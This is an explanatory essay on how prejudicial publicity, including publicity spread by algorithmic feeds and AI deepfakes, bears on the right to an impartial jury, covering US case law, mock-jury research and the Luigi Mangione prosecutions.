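# Algorithmic feeds, AI-generated content and the right to a fair jury trial

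## Jury trials, prejudicial publicity and the legal test

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens, usually twelve in a serious criminal trial, who hear a case and decide whether one side has proved it. Courts in the United States, England, Australia and other common-law countries expect jurors to decide only on the evidence they hear in the courtroom. Jurors also read news, watch documentaries and scroll through social media, and lawyers call this material prejudicial publicity when it risks turning jurors for or against one side. Pretrial publicity is news, posts, videos or commentary about a case that potential jurors see before the trial starts, and midtrial publicity is material of this kind that appears after the jurors are sworn in.

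Courts have worried for more than a century that newspaper coverage could prejudice jurors. Two newer technologies, recommender systems and generative AI, now shape much of what people see about a case. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform such as TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made by a generative AI model. Examples include a chatbot's summary of a murder case and a fake video of the suspect.

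### What jurors do, and how outside material reaches them

The judge determines the law and the jury decides the facts, according to the *Handbook for Trial Jurors* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In a criminal case, jurors must presume that the defendant is innocent, and the U.S. Courts explain that the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

*Twitter Taint* (Kistler, 2024) traces the jury to medieval England, where twelve men of the neighbourhood served because they knew the accused, and often judged him on public rumour. By contrast, the modern rule, in Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's standard 1907 statement, is that a verdict should be reached by evidence and argument in open court, "not by any outside influence, whether of private talk or public print."

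Jurors must decide a case only on the evidence presented in court, mostly because that evidence has been tested. A witness swears an oath and faces cross-examination, and the judge keeps out material that the rules of evidence forbid. A video in a feed goes through none of this, and the defendant may never learn that a juror saw it. The National Center for State Courts' *Jurors, the internet & social media* warns jurors that what they find outside the courtroom may be inaccurate, misleading or biased. Such material can also cause a mistrial, in which the judge ends the trial without a verdict.

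Outside material can reach jurors before they are selected, during the trial or while they deliberate. It did so at all three points in the case of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor convicted in 1954 of murdering his wife. The U.S. Supreme Court described the case in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966). For months before the trial, newspapers ran front-page editorials with titles such as "Why Isn't Sam Sheppard in Jail?", and the coroner questioned him at a televised inquest in a school gymnasium. All three Cleveland papers printed the names and addresses of the 75 people on the jury list, who then got letters and phone calls about the case. Once the trial began, the judge only suggested that jurors avoid the news. Two jurors admitted hearing the claim that a woman in prison had borne Sheppard's child, which no witness said in court. Officials kept the jurors together for the five days of deliberation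 but let them make phone calls without proper supervision.

Jurors can now come across news about their case without looking for it. The New York State Bar Association's *When Technology Threatens the Right to an Impartial Jury* describes how jurors in Sarah Palin's libel suit against the *New York Times* received push notifications about the case on their phones.

### The constitutional test

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused in a criminal prosecution the right to "a speedy and public trial, by an impartial jury". It also requires the trial to be held in the state and district where the crime happened, so a trial elsewhere is an exception that the defendant has to request. In older cases from state courts, the Supreme Court relied instead on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's life or liberty without due process of law. The right to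 a civil jury comes from the Seventh Amendment, but judges in civil trials also question jurors and tell them to avoid coverage of the case.

The legal meaning of "impartial" comes largely from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Leslie Irvin stood trial for one of six murders around Evansville, Indiana, after the prosecutor and police announced in press releases that he had confessed to all of them. The trial court moved the case only to the next county, which had about 30,000 inhabitants and where the newspapers carrying these stories reached about 95% of homes. The judge excused 268 of the 430 people on the jury panel because they had fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt. Eight of the twelve jurors chosen already thought he was guilty, though each promised to be fair.

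The justices held that jurors need not be "totally ignorant of the facts and issues involved", because an important case will reach almost anyone fit to serve. It is enough that a juror can set aside an opinion and decide on the evidence. But so many had admitted prejudice in Irvin's case that the justices gave the jurors' promises of impartiality little weight and threw out his conviction. Courts still cite the rule when they refuse to move a trial, and defendants still cite the reversal.

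The number of jurors who had already formed an opinion is less clear evidence of bias than *Irvin* suggests. In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), eight of the fourteen jurors and alternates (the substitutes who sit through a trial) admitted they had formed an opinion that the defendant was guilty of murder. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand. The trial was the defendant's second, held four years after the first, and the justices thought local anger had cooled in between.

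In *Sheppard*, the U.S. Supreme Court focused on the judge rather than the jurors. The trial judge had insisted that he could do nothing about the press, and the Court listed steps he could have taken. He could have limited the number of reporters, kept them away from the jury box, and kept witnesses away from the coverage. He could also have forbidden lawyers, witnesses, police and the parties to make prejudicial statements outside court. Where prejudicial news is reasonably likely to prevent a fair trial, a judge should postpone the case until the threat fades or move it to another county. The judge should also raise the question of isolating the jury without waiting for a lawyer to do so, and order a new trial if publicity during the proceedings threatens their fairness. The Court did not say that the months of hostile headlines alone were enough to void the verdict. It based its decision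 on the combination of those headlines and the disorder at the trial.

The current test dates from the prosecution of Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, the Houston energy company whose collapse in 2001 cost thousands of people their jobs and savings. The judge refused Skilling's request to move the trial out of Houston. In *Skilling v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2010) found, by six votes to three, that he had still received a fair trial. The Court first asked whether the publicity was so extreme that a court must presume prejudice without looking at the individual jurors. If it was not, the defendant must show that at least one juror was actually biased.

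The model for presumed prejudice is *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963). Police had filmed Wilbert Rideau in jail as he confessed to a bank robbery, a kidnapping and a killing, and a local television station showed the film three times, to audiences of between 24,000 and 53,000, in a parish of about 150,000 people. The justices overturned his conviction without even reading the record of jury selection. Against that example, the majority in *Skilling* weighed three things:

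- the size and character of the community, since more than 4.5 million people in the Houston area were eligible for jury duty;
- the nature of the publicity, which was unkind to Skilling but contained no confession or anything else that readers could not reasonably be expected to shut out;
- the time elapsed, which was more than four years between Enron's bankruptcy and the trial.

The Court added a fourth point "of prime significance": the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts while convicting him on nineteen. An appeal court can consider a split verdict, but a trial judge must decide about venue before there is a verdict, which is perhaps why later accounts of the test usually give only the first three points.

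On actual bias, the majority relied on the way the trial court had picked the jury. Some 400 people received a questionnaire of 77 questions, mostly the defence's own, and the judge then spent a day examining the remaining candidates one by one at the bench. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, found that about two-thirds of the 283 completed questionnaires expressed views suggesting a leaning towards conviction. One respondent had called Skilling "the biggest liar on the face of the earth". Sotomayor thought that a city this angry needed far more searching questions. The majority replied that the people with the harshest views had not ended up on the jury, and took this to mean that the process had worked.

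Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority's result but wanted a simpler rule, under which a defendant has a claim only if a biased juror actually sat. He objected to presumed prejudice because nobody can say at what level of hostility it begins. In practice, courts have set that level very high. *If Skilling Can't Get a Change of Venue, Who Can?* (Gross, 2013) found that successful challenges to venue under the constitutional standard had become increasingly rare.

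### The safeguards

Judges and legislators have these tools against publicity, though no single country uses all of them freely.

- Voir dire is the questioning of potential jurors, after which the judge can remove those who cannot be impartial (a challenge for cause) and each party can remove a limited number without giving a reason (a peremptory strike).
- A change of venue moves the trial to another place, or brings in jurors from there.
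- A continuance postpones the trial in the hope that attention will fade.
- Instructions are the judge's directions to jurors, among them to decide only on the evidence and to avoid coverage of the case.
- Sequestration houses the jurors apart from the public, with their access to media controlled, while the trial lasts.
- A gag order limits what parties, lawyers or witnesses may say publicly.
- Contempt by publication is the offence, in England, Australia and elsewhere, of publishing material that risks prejudicing a pending trial.

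In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court made it nearly impossible for American judges to stop the press from publishing about an ongoing case. Kneen's *True Crime Documentaries and the Right to a Fair Trial* describes the judge's resulting power as ending at the courthouse. US courts therefore rely on measures directed at the jurors, the trial's timing and location, and the people taking part in it, rather than restricting the publicity itself.

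### What feeds and generative AI change

The Supreme Court developed this test in cases about newspapers, radio and television. Recommender systems, which tend to favour posts that users are likely to react to, show case material to people who never looked for it. Laghai (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Publicity and the Right to a Fair Trial* that a juror who obeys every instruction not to search may still see posts about the trial in their usual apps. *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22* (2026), an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review Online*, argues that each of the three *Skilling* factors now carries less weight, because viral posts spread across the country within hours and stay online indefinitely. On this view, a large local population, a delay or a move to another county now gives a defendant less protection from publicity.

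Fabrication has also become easy. During Sheppard's trial, a Cleveland newspaper printed a "doctored" photograph of a bloodstained pillow. Now anyone, not just a newspaper, can make a deepfake, which is AI-generated or AI-altered audio or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not. Laghai gives the example of a false recording in which the accused confesses. Jurors who believed it would be in much the same position as the viewers in *Rideau*, except that the accused never confessed.

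### Whether the existing safeguards suffice

Courts mostly hold that a jury can be fair despite heavy publicity. In 2023 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the refusal to move the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer convicted of murdering George Floyd. Although video and commentary about the killing had spread worldwide, the court relied on the *Irvin* rule that jurors need not be ignorant of the case. Australia's High Court has reasoned similarly about notorious defendants, trusting the judge's directions to deal with what jurors may have heard.

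There are good reasons for this confidence. The trial judge lives in the community and watches each juror answer, which an appeal court cannot do from a transcript. Lawyers also tend to overestimate how closely other people follow the news. Fourteen of Skilling's sixteen jurors and alternates said that they had paid little attention to Enron, even though it had collapsed in their city. Juries can also still acquit in very well-known cases. When Karen Read, a Massachusetts woman charged with killing her boyfriend with her car, was retried in 2025, 90% of the potential jurors already knew of the case. The court still found a jury, which acquitted her of the killing. Kneen is less reassured, since much of the publicity had favoured Read and nobody can know whether the verdict reflected the evidence or the publicity.

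Many psychologists, and some legal scholars, doubt that jurors can set aside pretrial publicity as the law asks. In mock jury studies, where volunteers give verdicts with no legal effect, negative pretrial publicity makes guilty verdicts more common, and Laghai reports that instructions to disregard it help little or not at all. Laghai also faults the Australian High Court for trusting jurors' resilience without engaging with that research. Kistler objects to judges letting potential jurors assess their own bias, often with little evidence beyond the person's word. Tenzer (2019), in *Social Media, Venue, and the Right to a Fair Trial*, does not reject the constitutional test but argues that judges applying it must count social media along with newspapers, television and radio.

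Much of the dispute is about whether people can tell when an opinion is still influencing them. If they can, careful questions and a watchful judge will catch most of the bias, but if they cannot, an honest juror may pass every question and still lean towards conviction. The justices in *Irvin* suspected as much in 1961, when they wrote that an opinion once formed "unconsciously fights detachment". Real verdicts do not settle the question. Skilling's nine acquittals are good evidence that the jurors considered the counts separately, but they do not show how the same jurors would have decided the other nineteen had they never heard of Enron. An experiment can make that comparison, though its volunteers know that nobody will go to prison.

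## What experiments and trial records show about publicity and verdicts

Psychologists began testing the effect of publicity on jurors in the 1960s, and most of their experiments follow one plan. In a typical one, by Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough (2011), volunteers read news articles that were either hostile or friendly to the defendant in a murder case, or unrelated to it. A week later, they all watched the trial on video and decided whether the defendant was guilty. Both hostile and friendly publicity changed the verdicts and how believable the volunteers found the defendant.

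The group that read unrelated articles shows how often people convict on the trial evidence alone, and real courts have no such group. Researchers usually assign volunteers to groups at random, so any difference in verdicts should come from the articles rather than the people. The week between the articles and the trial gives volunteers some time to forget what they read. The trial evidence also has to leave room for doubt, so many researchers choose a case of middling strength, where they expect publicity to matter more than it would in a case with overwhelming evidence. Their results therefore describe the trials in which publicity is most likely to matter.

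*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011), a dissertation that reviews this research, describes one of the most realistic experiments, published by Padawer-Singer and Barton in 1975. The researchers drew people at random from the jury pools of a New York court, formed them into juries of twelve and played them a recording of a trial in a courtroom. Half the juries had first read a news story reporting that the defendant had a criminal record and had confessed. In the first run, many juries could not agree on a verdict, though individual jurors who had read the story were more likely to vote guilty. In the second run, the researchers allowed more time for deliberation, and the juries that had read the story convicted more often.

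At the other extreme, some researchers have given volunteers a few news stories and no trial, then asked for a verdict. Locatelli points out that these volunteers have only the prejudicial material to go on, and may fill the gaps with stereotypes. Such an experiment can show that publicity creates a first impression, but not whether that impression survives a trial.

### How large the effect is

Experiments have produced conflicting results, so researchers average them in a meta-analysis. Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe pooled 99 studies of publicity hostile to the defendant. They averaged 37 results measured before the volunteers had seen a trial separately from 68 measured after it. They expressed each result as a correlation (*r*), which is 0 if publicity makes no difference and 1 if it determines every judgement. The average was 0.323 before the trial and 0.163 after it. Seeing the trial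 seems to cut the effect by about half without removing it.

To illustrate, suppose 200 people watch the same trial, 100 after reading hostile publicity and 100 after reading something unrelated, and half of the 200 vote guilty. A correlation of 0.163 would mean that about 58 of the 100 who read the publicity vote guilty, compared with about 42 of the other 100. The pre-trial correlation of 0.323 would mean about 66 compared with 34.

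The gap is smaller when most jurors vote guilty anyway. If *p* is the share of all jurors who vote guilty, *r* is the correlation, and the two groups are the same size, the gap between them is 2*r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 80%, a correlation of 0.163 produces a gap of 13 percentage points, with 86.5% voting guilty in one group and 73.5% in the other. This is only a rough estimate because the calculation treats every result as a vote of guilty or not guilty, while some of the pooled studies had volunteers rate guilt on a scale.

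The effect also varies widely around the average. Locatelli and her colleagues estimated that the effect in a particular study could lie between −0.222 and 0.550 after the trial, depending on the study's design. It is therefore unsurprising when one experiment finds no effect, or finds that hostile publicity helped the defendant, and such a result does not refute the rest. Because of this variation, a judge cannot use the average to estimate the prejudice in a particular case.

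In the pooled results after trial, the effect was largest where the evidence was of moderate strength. It tended to be larger in homicide cases than in cases about sex offences or non-violent crimes, and it was smaller where researchers presented the trial more realistically. Since a real trial is more realistic than any of these presentations, the average may overstate the effect in a courtroom. It made no significant difference whether the volunteers were students or whether they deliberated.

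*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, pooled 98 results and included publicity that favoured the defendant. Hostile publicity was associated with more belief in guilt and favourable publicity with less. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime, the medium, the delay before the verdict and whether researchers counted the votes of individual jurors or of whole juries. It also differed between published and unpublished studies, which is a good reason to include both, as Locatelli's group also did. The Jury Expert (2014) cites an earlier meta-analysis, published by Steblay and three colleagues in 1999, for the same general conclusion that people who have seen negative publicity are more likely to find a defendant guilty than people who have seen less or none.

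The content of the publicity also matters. In Locatelli's own experiment, volunteers read one of four news articles and then the transcript of an assault trial. One article mentioned a confession, another a criminal record and a third that the suspect had resisted arrest, while the fourth was neutral. Readers of the confession article gave higher guilt ratings overall. Among volunteers given standard jury instructions, the effect of the criminal record article depended on their beliefs. Those who strongly believed that a record points to guilt rated the defendant guiltier than readers of the neutral article did, and those who did not believe it rated him less guilty. Reporting only the average rating for that article could hide these opposite effects.

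### How publicity changes a juror's judgement

Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, concluded that publicity can and does bias verdicts, but found far less direct evidence of how it does so. Psychologists have since worked mainly on three explanations, which are compatible with one another.

One explanation for publicity's effect on verdicts concerns how jurors take in evidence. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, a summary of research by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy of the University of South Florida, describes two versions. Under the story model, jurors form a narrative from what they know about a case, starting with the publicity. They may then ignore, play down or misread testimony that does not fit. Under predecisional distortion theory, jurors start to favour one side early and give too much weight to whatever supports it. The theories differ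 on whether the story or the preference comes first, but both imply that two people can honestly understand the same testimony differently.

A study of a fraud case in England fits this account. Honess, Charman and Levi asked people what they remembered of the news about the case, then showed them a six-hour video re-enactment of the trial over several days and recorded their thoughts as they watched. According to Locatelli, people who had remembered emotional material, such as the harm to the victims, were more likely to convict, while remembering factual material, such as the amount of money involved, made no difference. The emotional publicity appeared to affect verdicts by changing how people reasoned about the evidence during the trial. But the researchers did not control what people remembered, so those who felt strongly about the victims may have been both more likely to remember the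 emotional stories and more likely to convict.

If publicity changes how jurors see the evidence, that would explain how an opinion can keep influencing a juror without the juror noticing, as the justices in *Irvin* suspected.

The second explanation is that jurors forget where they learned something. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) had volunteers read either publicity about a case or unrelated stories, then watch the trial. Some then deliberated, while others worked alone, listing as many trial facts as they could remember. Locatelli reports that jurors who had read the publicity were more likely to vote guilty, whether they deliberated or not. After deliberating, they were also more likely to mistake details from the news for trial evidence. Those who had worked alone did not make this mistake. Perhaps hearing a detail repeated in the jury room makes it feel like something a witness said.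 Jurors who confuse the two sources would have trouble obeying an instruction to disregard what they read beforehand, because they would not know which facts it covers.

The third explanation is that deliberation may not correct a bias most jurors share. Courts generally assume that it corrects individual bias, since other jurors can object when somebody brings up a news story. But in their 1966 study of American juries, Kalven and Zeisel found that the majority view at the start of deliberation became the final verdict in more than 90% of trials. If most jurors have seen the same slanted coverage, they are likely to begin with the same view, and discussion may only harden it, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

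Locatelli cites some experiments in which deliberation weakened the effect of publicity, one in which it changed nothing and several in which it strengthened the effect. The strength of the case may explain part of this variation. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan found in 1999 that deliberating made jurors less likely to convict when the evidence was weak and more likely to convict when it was moderate. A researcher who picks a weak case is therefore likely to conclude that deliberation protects defendants. Since the pooled results show no significant effect of deliberation either way, courts have little reason to rely on it as a remedy for publicity.

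### Publicity against the prosecution

Most research and case law concern publicity that hurts the defendant, which is also the more common kind. In Ruva and Coy's 2020 experiment, which tested both kinds, publicity that hurt the prosecution had the stronger effect.

The University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* describes an experiment that used footage from the real trial of Debra Cummings, a Californian babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy in her care. She said he had fallen off a couch. The volunteers were 495 students in 96 juries of four to six people. About a third read six news articles slanted against Cummings, which mentioned that another child had died in her care. Another third read six articles slanted against the prosecution, which focused on the criminal past of the boy's parents and their lack of concern about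 his injuries. The rest read nothing about the case. A week later the volunteers watched a 21-minute cut of the trial, voted individually, deliberated for up to 25 minutes and voted again.

Ruva and Coy also varied the makeup of the juries. On "pure" juries everyone had read the same kind of material, and on "mixed" juries about half had read one kind and half another. There were six combinations, with 16 juries in each.

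Before deliberation, as expected, individual jurors who had read the articles against Cummings were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read the articles against the prosecution were the least likely. Deliberation affected the two groups differently. Juries made up entirely of people who had read the articles against the prosecution all acquitted. These jurors were also more inclined to acquit after deliberating than before, as group polarisation predicts.

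Juries on which everyone had read the articles against Cummings convicted only 38% of the time, or about six juries in sixteen. These jurors became more lenient as they talked, and by the end their votes did not differ significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing. Ruva and Coy suggest that discussion reminds jurors of the reasonable doubt standard and the need to protect the defendant. But deliberating with others who had read the same articles made their ratings of Cummings's and the parents' credibility more biased.

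The bias also spread to people who had read nothing. When they deliberated with people who had read the articles against the prosecution, their guilt ratings moved towards that group's. Seating some jurors who have not heard of the case may therefore not be enough, because they may pick up the publicity second-hand in the jury room, where no judge or lawyer is present to correct it.

The university announced that media coverage is more likely to push jurors towards acquittal than conviction, but the experiment is too narrow to support such a general claim. Cummings was acquitted at a retrial in 1994, so the evidence probably made acquittal easier to justify than conviction. Only the articles against the prosecution offered another explanation for the boy's death, and Ruva and Coy think this may be why those articles had such a strong effect. They acknowledge the limits of a student sample,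 a very short trial and brief deliberations, and caution that deliberation reduced bias here but does not commonly do so in other studies.

Publicity can also help a defendant. In the early 1980s, Greene and Loftus were running an experiment on eyewitness testimony when conviction rates suddenly dropped. Many volunteers said they had acquitted because of recent news about a man named Titus, who had been released after it emerged that the victim had identified the wrong person. Greene and Loftus then recruited members of the public and found that those who had heard about a mistaken identification were less likely to convict in the experimental case, even though the news had nothing to do with that defendant. In *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions*, Kovera (2002) ran two experiments to test whether the influence of this kind of publicity depends on jurors' gender, their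 attitudes and the slant of the coverage.

Fame can also help a defendant. Brown, Duane and Fraser (1997) found that people who had seen more of the former football star O.J. Simpson in the media were more likely to think him innocent of murder. The researchers attributed this to the one-sided attachment audiences can form to a celebrity.

Civil cases show a similar pattern. Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002), in *Pretrial publicity and civil cases*, found that volunteers who had read publicity against a defendant were more likely to find it liable than those who had read a neutral article or publicity against the plaintiff. Companies facing lawsuits may therefore have the same grounds as criminal defendants to complain about publicity.

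### Whether the laboratory results hold in real trials

*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm (2014)* describes an attempt to come closer to a real case by using a shadow jury, which follows an actual trial from outside the jury box and gives its own verdict. Of the mock jurors, 115 were eligible for jury service where the case arose and had come across the publicity in their daily lives. The researchers gave the publicity to another 156.

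Jurors in both groups tended to side with whichever party the coverage had favoured. Those who had seen more of it were more biased, and the effect lasted through the trial. There was no significant difference between people exposed in daily life and those exposed in the experiment, which suggests that giving someone a set of articles is a fair imitation of ordinary exposure. With groups of this size, though, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. People who follow a local case closely may also have started with stronger views about crime or the police.

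The strongest evidence on the other side comes from real verdicts. *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes* (Bruschke and Loges, 1999) compared more than 300 federal murder trials from the early 1990s by the number of news stories each had received. The results below are as given by Oregon State University and by Loges in an interview with WNYC.

| News stories about the case | Share of defendants convicted |
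|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 1 to 5 | 92% |
| 6 to 10 | 68% |
| 11 or more | 81–82% |

The percentages do not rise down the table, which suggests that publicity does not steadily increase the chance of conviction. The difference between the first and last rows is not statistically significant. A later study of over 800 prosecutions for murder or bank robbery in three large cities also found no relationship between coverage and convictions. It did find that defendants in heavily covered cases got longer sentences, which Loges thinks may reflect the seriousness of the crimes or judges' reluctance to look soft.

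These figures cover actual convictions, unlike mock jury studies, but they measure publicity crudely. Locatelli notes that Bruschke and Loges counted any article that mentioned the crime or the people involved, without recording whether it was hostile or what it revealed. A brief report of an arrest therefore counted the same as a leaked confession. The count also included stories about the trial itself, which jurors could not have read before it began. The researchers did not assess the evidence, because doing so for 300 cases would have cost too much. Loges guesses that a case gets a handful of routine stories when the evidence is clear and longer coverage when it is disputed. If so, weaker cases get more coverage, and their weakness could hide a real effect of publicity.

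The first study may also have been too small to detect an effect. If, for illustration, 50 of the trials had heavy coverage, 150 had none, and the overall conviction rate was about 80%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two groups' conviction rates. The average laboratory effect would predict a gap of the same size at that conviction rate, so a study this small would miss it about half the time. The larger study had a better chance of detecting an effect, so its failure to find one is harder to dismiss.

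Researchers have also found a link between publicity and verdicts in real trials. Devine and four colleagues (2009) used questionnaires to study criminal cases in Indiana, asking judges and lawyers about the evidence and publicity, and jurors about the verdict. Locatelli reports that publicity was still related to the verdict after they allowed for the strength of the evidence. When they grouped the cases by whether the evidence was weak, moderate or strong, the relationship was significant only in the moderate cases. That matches the laboratory results and suggests why an average over all trials might show little effect. The measure of publicity was again rough, since it rested largely on whether the judge thought there had been a significant amount or had removed jurors who had seen it, but it did identify cases that someone in the courtroom regarded as affected.

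Bruschke, who calls the evidence "still a little equivocal", thinks psychologists have greatly overstated the effect of pretrial publicity. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* sets out his objections. One is that people forget quickly, and real defendants often wait six months to two years for trial, whereas mock jurors usually wait days or weeks. In a study he cites by Neil Vidmar of Duke University, people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one could recall the name.

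Jurors who forget a name may still keep an impression. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant found that jurors who no longer remember where a detail came from may be more likely to treat it as evidence. In a 1990 experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, delay reduced the effect of factual publicity but not of emotional publicity. Bruschke's point is strongest for routine coverage that stops after the arrest and weaker for a case that stays in the news until the trial.

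He also objects to the selection of studies in an influential 1997 review by Studebaker and Penrod, and argues that the usual flaws in mock jury research all tend to inflate the effect. Loges similarly criticizes the use of students, extremely prejudicial material and juries that never deliberate. Locatelli's pooled results support these criticisms only in part. Neither student samples nor the absence of deliberation made a significant difference, but more realistic trials produced smaller effects.

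Other critics suspect that the experiments themselves create the bias. Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998) found that hostile publicity raised guilt ratings after the trial only among volunteers who had also given an opinion before it. Being asked early may have committed them to a view. But Locatelli and her colleagues pooled 68 post-trial results and found that asking beforehand made no difference. Volunteers may also guess what a researcher is looking for, though that can push the results either way. Simon (1966) recruited people for a study on the "problem of trial publicity" and found that a sensational article lost its influence once they had heard the trial and the judge's warning. Some of them may have been trying to show that they could be fair.

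Vidmar (2002), in *Case Studies of Pre- and Midtrial Prejudice in Criminal and Civil Litigation*, also criticises the experiments, arguing from real cases that many simulations define prejudicial publicity poorly. Real prejudice could still be as strong as the laboratory kind, or stronger, because a few articles handed out in a classroom may leave out much of what turns a community against someone.

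The most important difference between the two sides may be what they measure. A mock jury study usually isolates the effect of publicity, while a trial record shows the outcome after the judge and lawyers have tried to counter it. Loges credits the courts' remedies with making publicity a non-issue as long as lawyers and judges use them, which is compatible with a substantial effect in the laboratory. In 1986 Carroll and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help to settle the matter by comparing a group that sees no publicity, one that sees it, and one that sees it and then goes through a full set of remedies. Locatelli found that researchers had rarely tested several remedies together, and that the combinations varied too widely for her to conclude much about them from her meta-analysis. So far, the trial records give courts some reason to think that their safeguards work as a package,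 but no way to tell which of them are effective.

### Publicity on social media

Most of these experiments used material resembling newspaper or television reports. Ruva (2024), in *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*, counts social media as pretrial publicity alongside traditional coverage. Few experiments so far, however, have presented a case through posts, comments, podcasts or short videos. Huckstepp (2019) addressed social media in an undergraduate thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Pretrial Publicity and Juror Perception of Defendant Culpability*. Williams (2022) asked whether the effect of publicity depends on the medium and the juror's age in a master's thesis at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, *Do age and media type influence the effects of pretrial publicity*.

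In 1994 Ogloff and Vidmar found that people who had seen newspaper coverage of a case, video coverage or both were all more likely to think the defendant guilty than people who had seen neither. Among these three groups, belief in guilt was highest in those who had seen both and lowest in those who had only read the newspaper, but the differences were not significant. The shadow jury study found more bias in people who had seen more coverage. A recommender system that keeps showing someone clips about a case could therefore have a larger effect than the six articles Ruva and Coy gave their volunteers.

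Repetition would also weaken Bruschke's argument about forgetting, because a juror who saw a clip two years ago may see it again the week before the trial. On the other hand, people pay less attention to much of what they scroll past than to an article a researcher has asked them to read, so an experiment in which everyone reads carefully could overstate the effect of a feed. Unlike the articles in these experiments, posts show how many other people agree. Jurors in the Padawer-Singer and Barton experiment had to wait for deliberation to learn what anyone else thought of the defendant.

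## The Mangione prosecutions: publicity chosen by recommendation feeds

On December 4, 2024, a masked gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, as he arrived at a Manhattan hotel. Five days later, police in Altoona, Pennsylvania, arrested Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old from a wealthy Maryland family. New York State and the federal government both charged him over the killing. Social media users immediately began posting about the case, and much of what they posted favoured the accused.

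### Folk hero and extremist

Researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks extremism online, counted more than 1.15 million posts about Mangione on X (formerly Twitter) on the day of his arrest (Finkelstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024, *Killing with Applause*). His own account had about 5,000 followers before the shooting and gained more than 400,000. Within 48 hours of police naming him as a suspect, people had posted "Free Luigi" more than 47,000 times, and users of X and Reddit had reacted to those posts about 793,000 times.

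The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also studies extremism, counted over 50,000 posts that used the word "hero" about Mangione in the three days after his arrest, in *Veneration of Luigi Mangione shows widespread support for vigilante violence* (2024). Among the 30 top trending posts about him on X on December 16, more than half were supportive and the rest were neutral. One of the 30, which praised his looks and called for his release, had nearly 3 million views. On TikTok, the hashtag #luigimangione had over 65,000 posts by April 2026, according to *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22*, and an NBC News clip reporting that a judge had dismissed his state terrorism charges drew nearly 500,000 likes.

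A post containing the word "hero" may be a joke, a complaint about insurance or a sincere defence of murder. Stewart and Laperle (2025), in *#Free Luigi Between Playful Resistance and Rupture*, analysed 145 TikTok posts and 3,486 comments. They found political, religious ("Luigi as Jesus") and sexual themes and invented alibis, often several in one post. Someone who laughed at a fake alibi may not have formed an opinion about the verdict.

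Finkelstein and colleagues also asked 1,021 US residents to rate how justified the killing was on a seven-point scale. They counted every answer other than "not at all justified" as at least partial approval, a generous measure by which 44% approved. Approval was 23% among people who spent the least time on social media (up to 1.3 hours a day) and 64% among those who spent the most (5.4 hours or more). The researchers took this as evidence that social media encourages people to justify violence. But age is an obvious alternative explanation, since 79% of respondents aged 18 to 27 approved, against 21% of those aged 60 to 78. In the main text, the researchers dismiss age as insignificant once other factors are held constant, but their appendix lists it as a significant predictor with far stronger statistical support than social media use. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show that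 feeds changed anyone's mind.

Other people treated Mangione as a symbol of extremism. ISD found neo-Nazis and militant anarchists praising the attack, and one neo-Nazi Telegram channel predicted that an acquittal would practically legalise political assassination. Officials in Washington also treated him as a symbol, and their statements became the subject of a long court dispute.

### What officials posted, and the defence motion

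In April 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, announced that federal prosecutors would seek the death penalty for Mangione. A federal grand jury, the group of citizens who decide whether to bring charges, had not yet indicted him. She called the killing "a premeditated, cold-blooded assassination that shocked America", as CBS News (2025) reported, and followed the announcement with Instagram posts. Eleven days before the indictment, she told Fox News, "If there was ever a death case, this is one."

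The federal judge, Margaret Garnett, responded that month by ordering prosecutors to make sure that everyone up to Bondi knew about the court's Local Criminal Rule 23.1, which restricts what the prosecution may say publicly before a trial. On September 18 President Donald Trump said on Fox News that Mangione "shot someone in the back as clear as you're looking at me". The White House posted the clip on X. Chad Gilmartin, a Justice Department spokesman, reposted it, commenting that the president was "absolutely right", and a second senior official, Brian Nieves, shared it again. Within days the White House press secretary called Mangione a "left wing assassin", and the presidential adviser Stephen Miller cited him as an example of "radical left terrorism", according to All Rise News' *Luigi Mangione case*. Mangione's lawyers deny that he belongs to any such movement.

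Garnett found that Gilmartin and Nieves might have broken the rule. She demanded a sworn explanation and warned that further violations could bring fines or findings of contempt. The prosecutors replied that the two men were not on the trial team and that the department had told them to remove the posts. They also said the defence had "no evidence that any prospective juror has been exposed to or affected by" the posts, according to Courthouse News' *Legal experts say Trump DOJ tweets make life harder for prosecutors* (2025).

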